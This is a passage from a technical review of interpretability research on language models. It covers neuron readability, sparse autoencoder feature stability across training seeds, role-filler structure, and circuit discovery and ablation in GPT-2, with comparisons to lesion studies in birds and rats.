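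In the simulation test, which was harder, a model used a neuron's description to estimate its strong activations token by token. When the researchers removed the neuron and substituted these estimates, they reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are better evidence than the audit because a description that merely sounded coherent would fail these tests.

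Tigges and colleagues also define a neuron's job differently. They group its activations into "modes" by which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use them, not by whether a person finds the texts similar. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are mixed. One responds mainly to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. A person might count these as two unrelated topics or as one response to similar spellings.

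Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by a positive or negative number, so its contribution can be more uniform than the texts that activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in seemingly unrelated texts about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

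Readable neurons also have some practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that adjusting neurons steers a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but better than keyword search.

### How the critics replied

The first objections were to the size of the claim, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports several of them. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. This could be true even if individual neurons are readable, because knowing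 what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how a very large number of them produce an answer. Cammarata also accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Tigges and colleagues had found that for each token they could set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero, within the groups of neurons the model had selected, and raise its prediction error by only 2.9%. In late November, a more detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 models had to keep to limit the error to the same rise. In four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

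| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's low figure also left out a group of neurons that is active for every token. With that group included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

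This reply shows that an explanation can be too long for anyone to read even when each of its parts is clear. Explaining one particular behaviour, though, may take far fewer neurons than preserving all of a model's predictions. Despite its title, the reply doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job, because all 286,000 neurons could still have clear jobs. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of the 90% figure.

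The two sides may also be describing different places in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The layer sizes in GPT-2 small support the expectation about the residual stream. Its 36,864 neurons all add vectors to a 768-dimensional stream. At most 768 of those vectors can be perpendicular to each other, so unless the neurons largely repeat each other, the stream has to hold overlapping directions even if each neuron represents only one feature.

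If that is right, neurons are good units for describing what happens inside a layer of neurons, at least when they activate strongly, but not for describing what passes between layers. The evidence also comes from models whose weights are public. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures, but thinks some of the work probably carries over.

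### A language localiser for language models

Even if single neurons are readable, a researcher may want to study a larger part of the network, such as the set of neurons responsible for language. In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for such a set using the localiser that neuroscientists use to find the human language network. They selected the units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with strings of non-words.

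*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises results for 18 language models. Ablating the units selected by the localiser impaired performance on language tests far more than ablating random units of the same kind. The selected units' activity also matched the human language network more closely than the random units' activity did. The localiser selected units using only their activity, so the impairment is independent evidence that these units are important.

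But units can be important without being specific to language. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that setting a unit to zero can push a network far outside its normal range. For example, zeroing a unit that is always close to 50 is a drastic change even if it carries no information about language, while zeroing one that varies between −1 and 1 is a small change. If the localiser tends to select units with extreme values and random selection seldom does, zeroing the localiser's units will do more damage for reasons unrelated to language. Replacing each unit's value with its average would be a fairer test. So would checking whether the damage is worse for language than for other abilities, though this is hard in a model that receives every task as text.

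The choice of contrast matters too, as it did for the face area. Sentences differ from non-words in grammar and meaning, but also in how common their tokens are, because models usually have to build non-words from short, unusual pieces. A unit that responds to common tokens could be mistaken for a language unit. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) used a narrower contrast, acceptable against unacceptable sentences, and kept the top 5% of neurons in each module. A unit that responded equally to any sentence would be in AlKhamissi's set but not in this one. However, a top-5% rule selects that share of neurons whether or not the model has a distinct set for grammar.

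The second study also used a different unit. Earlier work on grammar had used single coordinates of the residual stream, taken from the outputs of whole transformer blocks. By the rotation argument, nothing in the design makes those coordinates special, so neurons are the better choice.

Localisers can each be reliable and still select different units. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applied eight localisers for social reasoning and related abilities to 20 models. The selected units were broadly reproducible when the researchers held back some of the test material, but different sets of localisers appeared to pick out different parts of the network.

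The clearest test of specificity is in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), which located Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 models and ablated each set. Removing the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English-selective neurons reliably hurt English more than Chinese in only five.

When the researchers combined the results of the two ablations, the effect was positive in every model, so the neurons were selective to some degree. The first result alone could mean that Chinese is more fragile in these models and suffers more from any damage, but then the extra harm to Chinese would appear with both ablations and cancel out in the combined result. Most models have some language-specific structure, but which language had its own neurons, and how cleanly they separated, depended on how the researchers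 measured a neuron's importance.

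## Do learned features divide a network in only one way?

A network's architecture specifies its neurons, but researchers have to find its features. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of directions and reconstructs a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. If every training run of the SAE produced the same dictionary, that would be some evidence that the network has one natural division into features.

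### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder takes a vector of activations **x** from one place in the network and computes

**z** = *σ*(**Ex** + **e**)

**x̂** = **Dz** + **b**.

Each number *z*ᵢ in **z** is the activation of one latent. The function *σ* sets most of these numbers to zero and lets none be negative. Each latent also has a direction of length 1, which is a column of **D**. The output **x̂** is the constant **b** plus the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts **E**, **D**, **e** and **b** to make

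‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

as small as possible on average. The first term measures how badly the output copies the input, and the second penalises activity, so that few latents are active at once. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and simply keeps the *k* largest activations.

According to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, many researchers hoped to find a list of a model's features that was unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature could be split into simpler ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention a practical reason for wanting such a list, which is that someone who had it might be able to check that the model will never lie.

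### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 small. They added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the error in rebuilding the activations. If the error fell, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information and was now adding it twice, so they swapped the overlapping latents instead.

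They couldn't try every combination, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as new if its cosine with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary were new compared with the 768-latent one. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a cosine with it of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher on text where this latent was active than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher. Each doubling up to 12,288 latents added more new ones. So small dictionaries leave some things out, rather than just describing everything more coarsely.

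Large dictionaries have a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to represent a blue square, but a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the two latents have a total activation of 2, while a single "blue square" latent can produce the same vector with an activation of 1.41. The penalty on total activation therefore favours the combinations, even if the network works with colours and shapes separately.

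Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary's 49,152 latents. This autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each latent. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein split into entries including science, famous people, German things, space, and words that begin with E. The researchers gave a language model the labels of a latent's entries and asked it to pick the latent's own label out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

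The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also represent something that none of its parts do. Writing a direction as a sum also doesn't show that the network computes with the parts. Still, the second autoencoder's entries closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, which is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations. A larger dictionary is more complete but less atomic. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, much as neuroscientists choose the number of parcels in some brain atlases.

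### The same data with different starting weights

Researchers choose the dictionary size deliberately, but the random seed, the number from which a program generates the starting weights, should not matter. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the latents of two runs one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the weights that determine when a latent is active (the rows of **E**) and once using its direction. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

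The runs shared only 30% of their features for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents in Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for dictionaries of about 33,000 in the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the others.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict the latent's activity with a score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. A single run therefore probably misses many interpretable features.

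The runs agreed less when the dictionary was larger or when more latents were active at once, and more after longer training. Paulo and Belrose think the main cause is that training has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the activations, but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

### Ninety-six autoencoders

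When a latent has no match in one other run, it might be an accident of its own run, or it might turn up in most of the runs nobody has made. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to find out. Each had 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time, and only the starting weights differed. For each latent in one run, they calculated

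*p* = (number of other runs with a latent whose cosine is at least 0.7) / 95.

A latent counted as stable if *p* was at least 0.95, which means a match in 91 or more of the other runs, and as unstable if *p* was at most 0.05, which means a match in four or fewer. About half the latents were stable and between 8 and 10% were unstable. (Two tables in the paper give slightly different figures for this setting.) The average *p* was about 0.75.

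This looks like much more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the test was easier to pass because it compared only the directions. The models and layers also differed, and stability varied a lot between them. The unstable share was 0.5% in one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 47% in a layer of Pythia 160M with a larger dictionary. More training reduced the unstable share only up to a point, and in the main GPT-2 setting about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

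Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable latents did far more harm than switching off unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next token. This was true even though they switched off four times as many unstable latents, to account for those being active less often.

The two groups' labels also differed. Among latents with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responded to words that start with "Tor", and a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

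The unstable latents still had some structure. Their directions were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space than those of the stable latents, and this part was similar from run to run. The main axes of one run's unstable latents described a second run's unstable latents almost as well as the second run's own axes did. Different runs seemed to find the same subspace, a flat region such as a line or plane inside a larger space, but divide it along different directions.

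The overlap alone is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the region is large. It takes up 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions by the researchers' measure of effective dimension, so two such regions would overlap considerably even if they were unrelated. More convincing evidence comes from a classifier trained to identify one run's unstable latents from their directions. It did nearly as well on other runs, which requires the unstable directions to differ from the rest in a consistent way across runs.

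Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the effect in artificial data. They made 80 features with directions scattered through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more that all lay in one plane. Separate runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run, although the planes found by different runs were clearly more alike than chance would predict. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make their latents unstable, but the researchers say it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

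### Three directions in a plane

A smaller example shows how two dictionaries can differ completely and be equally good. Take three arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every point in the plane lies on one of the arrows' lines or between two of them, so positive multiples of at most two arrows will always reach it. Now turn the whole set by 60°, so that the arrows point to 60°, 180° and 300°. The new set can also reach every point with at most two arrows. For points at distance 1 from the centre, the activations are:

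| Direction of the point | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| **0°** | 0° arrow: 1 | 60° arrow: 1; 300° arrow: 1 |
| **30°** | 0° arrow: 1.15; 120° arrow: 0.58 | 60° arrow: 1.15; 300° arrow: 0.58 |
| **60°** | 0° arrow: 1; 120° arrow: 1 | 60° arrow: 1 |

Each arrow in one set is 60° away from the nearest arrows in the other, a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual threshold of 0.7 the two dictionaries have no features in common. Yet both rebuild every point exactly, and anyone who knows the activations in one set can calculate them for the other. The labels could still differ, because the 0° latent is active for points between −120° and 120°, and the 60° latent for points between −60° and 180°. A person would see different examples for each latent and might find a sensible description for each.

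Training a TopK autoencoder with *k* = 2 favours neither set, so which one it learns depends on the starting weights. Adding a penalty on total activation can favour one set if the data are uneven. If most points lie near 0°, 120° and 240°, the total activation for a typical point is about 1 with the first set and about 2 with the second, so training will favour the first. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, the average totals are equal and the penalty favours neither set.

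This may help explain why Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, got more agreement with a penalty than with TopK, and more with a small *k* than with a large one. With *k* = 1, only the first set could rebuild points at 0°, 120° and 240° exactly.

### Can better training make the runs agree?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) give the most optimistic reply to these results in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They paired the latents from separate SAE training runs on Pythia 160M and got an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with TopK. The average was 0.96 for the most frequently active group of latents and 0.51 for the rarest. Paired latents with similar directions usually had labels with similar meanings too.

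The 0.80 is an average cosine, not the share of features that the runs had in common. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80 but only half would pass the usual threshold. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the most agreement, which is reasonable for showing what is possible but is weaker evidence about dictionaries trained in the usual way. They also ignored the sign of the cosine. By their measure, the two sets of arrows agree perfectly, because the 0° arrow has an exact opposite at 180°. But activations can't be negative, so a latent can't replace one that points the opposite way. Such pairs may be rare in real dictionaries, but a signed cosine avoids the problem.

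They support their case with a theorem from earlier work on sparse dictionaries. The theorem requires that two different combinations of at most *k* latents never give the same output. If this condition holds, then given the right examples, only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its entries. The three arrows break the condition because they add up to zero, so the sum of the first two equals the negative of the third. The condition can also fail wherever many latents lie in a small subspace.

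The theorem also requires a huge number of examples, *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* latents from the dictionary. For Song and colleagues' test on artificial data, with 16 latents and *k* = 3, this comes to 940,800. They used 50,000, and TopK still recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.97. Recovery in this easy case took fewer examples than the theorem requires. But with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, no data set could be large enough, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether the features would be recovered.

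Another of their tests shows that separate runs can learn different latents while still recovering the true features closely. When the dictionary had 160 latents for 80 true features, the best matches to the true features had an average cosine of 0.95, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77. The spare latents gave each run several good ways to represent the same feature.

Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than the ordinary design with a penalty, the opposite of what the other two groups found. They note that many latents in their ordinary dictionaries were rarely active and contributed little to the average. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, the designs that agreed more also tended to rebuild the activations less well:

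| Design | Average active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized the autoencoder's weights instead of its activations. In a small Pythia model, the share of live latents that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case. The number of shared latents may therefore have grown much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699).

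The surviving latents were more useful for steering the model's output. Adding a latent's direction to the model's activations changed the text in the expected way 13% of the time, compared with 6% without the penalty. These figures include only latents that received a valid label. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they didn't train a small one without the penalty to check.

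Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by combining runs. They pooled the latents from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. The extra training made some latents less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. The method takes a lot of compute because it requires several full training runs, and by design it leaves out features that appear in only a few of them.

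### Plausible labels from untrained networks

Good labels are not enough to show that a latent corresponds to something the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights were random. In many settings, especially in the larger models, a language model could label the resulting latents about as accurately as those from the trained models.

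The labels may have been correct. A network with random weights tends to turn the same word into similar vectors, so a latent can respond reliably to that word. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the label scores fell nearly to chance. The overall score did not reflect one difference between the networks: latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

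In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made part of the autoencoder random but left the language model unchanged. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 when their latents were used to edit the model's knowledge, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

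Agreement between runs distinguishes a trained network from a random one better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still had good label scores. So if a latent recurs across many seeds, that is some evidence that it reflects what the network learned.

But runs can also agree because of how they were set up. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, had started from the same random seed, and they suspect that this explains another group's success in matching latents between layers. The geometric brain maps, which divide the cortex by position alone, were reproducible for a similar reason. Runs with different seeds still share a training objective. If that objective favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square",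 every large dictionary may contain the combination, and their agreement would not be evidence that the network uses it.

### Roles and fillers

Sparse autoencoders model an activation as a sum of features. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky propose that some of the units are products. They start from the fact that a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If the vector for "cats chase dogs" is the sum of the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", then "dogs chase cats" has the same vector.

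Their solution uses a filler, such as "cats", and a role, such as "subject". Each has its own vector, and the network combines them by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. Suppose "cats" is (1, 0), "dogs" is (0, 1), "subject" is (1, 1) and "object" is (1, −1). Then, leaving out the verb:

- "Cats" as subject gives (1, 1, 0, 0) and "dogs" as object gives (0, 0, 1, −1), which add up to (1, 1, 1, −1).
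- "Dogs" as subject gives (0, 0, 1, 1) and "cats" as object gives (1, −1, 0, 0), which add up to (1, −1, 1, 1).

The two sentences now have different vectors, and a later component can work out which word has which role. In general, the proposal is that

**x** ≈ **W**(Σᵢ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ) + **b**,

where **f**ᵢ and **r**ᵢ are the filler and role vectors, ⊗ is this kind of multiplication, and **W** and **b** fit the result into the network's own space.

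McCoy and colleagues trained such equations to approximate the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for the variable part of the input with the equations' output in every layer. With the best choice of roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal.

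They could also edit single pairs. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vectors for "polite" describing the object and added those for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if the economists were polite. This kind of edit worked 98% of the time, and the average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90%.

An ordinary dictionary could imitate these results with a separate latent for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With 1,000 words and 20 roles, it would need 20,000 latents, while the products need only 1,020 vectors. To test whether the pairs have this structure, McCoy and colleagues left some of them out when fitting the equations. For example, they left out every list with C in third place. The equations still predicted the activations for the missing pairs well enough to beat a strong chance baseline for nearly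 all the networks. The main exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one small transformer. If each pair had its own unrelated direction, the equations could not have predicted the missing ones.

This is strong evidence for some product structure, but it doesn't show which roles the network uses. The researchers chose the roles to test, and a detailed scheme can always reproduce a simpler one, because a role such as "second from the left and third from the right" contains all the information in "second from the left". Like the residual stream, the role and filler vectors have no fixed axes, because a change in **W** can compensate for any rotation. The roles were easy to state in advance because the inputs were mostly short and followed set patterns, but stating them would be much harder for ordinary text.

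### Scale, axes or kind?

Some of the differences between small and large dictionaries are a matter of scale. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split in a larger dictionary into latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text, all nested inside the original. The nine combinations of colour and shape likewise subdivide both the three colours and the three shapes, but colours and shapes overlap without either nesting inside the other. The missing "make sure" latent, by contrast, was an omission from the small dictionary that a larger one corrected.

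Disagreements between seeds come at least partly from the choice of axes. If two runs cover the same subspace in different directions, both describe it accurately, and reconstruction alone may not show which is better. Testing whether later components read some of the directions and not others could settle the question. Until then, it is safer to state a finding about an unstable latent as a claim about the subspace than about that one direction. The choice of axes doesn't explain every disagreement, because some features are so rare that a run may miss them altogether, and some disappear with more training.

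Sums and products are different kinds of unit, and we can test which fits better because they make different predictions about pairs that the fitted model has never seen. On the tasks McCoy and colleagues studied, the results favour products. A latent for "cats as subject" may still correctly identify one direction that the network uses, without showing that the direction is built from two parts that also occur elsewhere.

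## Do circuits single out one mechanism?

After choosing a unit, whether heads, neurons or latents, researchers still have to work out which units combine to produce a given behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as the minimal part of a network responsible for a task. If a network has two separate routes to the same answer and either is enough, it has two minimal circuits, although the definition suggests that each task has only one.

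### How researchers find a circuit

The usual search goes like this:

1. Choose a behaviour and a number *F* that measures how well the network does it.
2. Write pairs of prompts: an original, and a corrupted version without the information the task needs.
3. Run the network on the original, but replace one component's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. If *F* changes a lot, the component matters. Researchers call this activation patching.
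4. Look for earlier components that feed the ones already found, and repeat.
5. Replace everything outside the proposed circuit, and check whether the behaviour survives.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper's *F* was the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The corrupted prompts were the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

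They refined step 3 so that a replacement affected only what a head sent directly to a chosen target, without passing through other heads. Working backwards from the prediction, they found 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal that the name is a repeat |
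| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Bring this information to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

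The heads appear to carry out a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the one left. Wang and colleagues tested some of the roles separately. When they calculated what a name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The circuit also helped Wang and colleagues find a weakness in the network. If the network relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the network rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

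On its own, the circuit kept 87% of the original score difference. But a targeted search found a set of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole network differently, with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original difference of 3.56. So the circuit is missing something that the network can use. The experiments also left the layers of neurons in place throughout. Removing any one of these layers except the first did little harm, but removing all the layers after the first together made the task impossible.

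### How the choices affect the result

Wang and colleagues' own experiments show how much patching results depend on the corrupted prompt. They replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with output from sentences in which the position of the first "John" had changed. This lowered the score by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using sentences with different names in the same positions lowered it by less than 8% as much. The heads pass on where the repeated name is, not which name it is, so a researcher who used only the second kind of prompt might have concluded that they hardly matter.

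The type of ablation matters as well. Suppose a head's output is 5 whenever a name is repeated and 3 otherwise. There are at least three ways to remove it:

- Set the output to zero. This takes away 5, including a constant 3 that later components may rely on.
- Replace it with its average over sentences like the Mary and John one. A name is repeated in all of them, so the average is 5 and nothing changes.
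- Replace it with its average over sentences with three different names. This takes away 2, which is exactly the part that signals repetition.

Wang and colleagues chose the third method because setting outputs to zero gave noisy results.

The measure of success also determines what counts as part of the circuit. A head that raises the scores of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the difference between them, so this *F* doesn't measure its contribution, even if the network can't predict a name without it. The circuit for choosing between two names may therefore differ from the circuit for producing the right word. GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3% of cases, but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the network's accuracy on the task at about 80%.

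Even with the prompts, ablation and measure fixed, more than one circuit can pass the same test. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit matched the full network's score difference more closely, coming within 0.1 of it, while theirs was 0.46 away. The simpler circuit did worse when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, which is a good reason to prefer the larger one, but both did badly in the most demanding search for missing parts.

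### Counting every circuit in a small network

GPT-2 has too many possible circuits for anyone to check them all, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search completely. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them gave the right answer every time.

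They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates and found an average of about 536 per circuit. An even smaller network shows how one set of activations can have two interpretations. Its output is 0.5*n*₁ − 1.5*n*₂ − 0.5*n*₃ + 0.5, and its three neurons have these values:

| Inputs | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both 0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **One is 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
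| **Both 1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two accounts of the network fit every row of the table. If we count any value of *n*₁ above 0 as "on", *n*₁ detects that at least one input is 1, and the network computes "at least one, but not both". If we count only the value 2 as "on", *n*₁ detects that both inputs are 1, and the network computes "not both, and not neither".

An intervention can decide between these two accounts. If we set both inputs to 0 but force *n*₁ to 2, the output becomes 1, as the first account predicts, while the second predicts 0. But interventions don't always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the intermediate steps of either algorithm should. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

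As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations the circuit search found rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because two circuits that differ by one superfluous connection count separately. Many of the 85 may be versions of the same idea. But the two algorithms for XOR differ in their intermediate steps, so the ambiguity is about how the network computes XOR as well as where.

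The implications for large language models are much less clear. In the small networks, adding parts increased the number of explanations and adding tasks reduced it, and large language models have more parts and perform many more tasks. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits, and any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through each of them. However, those last layers had only three neurons each, and the task was easy. The experiments show that the usual tests don't guarantee a unique explanation, but not how many explanations a typical language-model circuit has.

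### Removing a part from a network and from a brain

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by accident. To check for name movers they had missed, they removed all the known ones at once, and the score difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over. Before the removal, four of these behaved much like name movers, while the others did various things, such as copying both names equally.

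A small drop like this can hide a large contribution. Suppose the name movers provide 3 points of the difference, and removing them makes later heads provide an extra 2.8. The measured effect is then 0.2, although the name movers provide nearly all of the difference in the intact network. Wang and colleagues suspect that this compensation comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. Compensation is hard to correct for because its size varies from one input to another, according to a 2024 study by Rushing and Nanda that Hu and colleagues cite.

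The zebra finch experiments mentioned earlier show how removal can mislead in the opposite direction. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied a region called Nif, which sends signals to HVC, the region thought to generate the timing of the song. In five birds, they injected Nif with a drug that silences neurons. Within about 20 minutes, these birds were producing variable, unstructured sounds like those of a young bird starting to learn. In another five birds, they destroyed Nif. These birds didn't sing for two days, but when they started again, their songs were close to normal.

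The birds had not practised in the meantime, so relearning can't explain the recovery. To see what had changed, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side, which they managed in four birds. HVC's activity fell sharply at first, but its pattern during song returned over the next few days. Destroying more of Nif disturbed HVC more. In a computer model, HVC neurons that adjusted their own sensitivity after losing input from Nif recovered in a similar way. Most likely, Nif normally helps to keep HVC active enough to work, and the song itself is stored elsewhere.

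The result was similar in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex badly disrupted their performance, but rats with permanent damage there performed normally when tested 5 to 10 days later.

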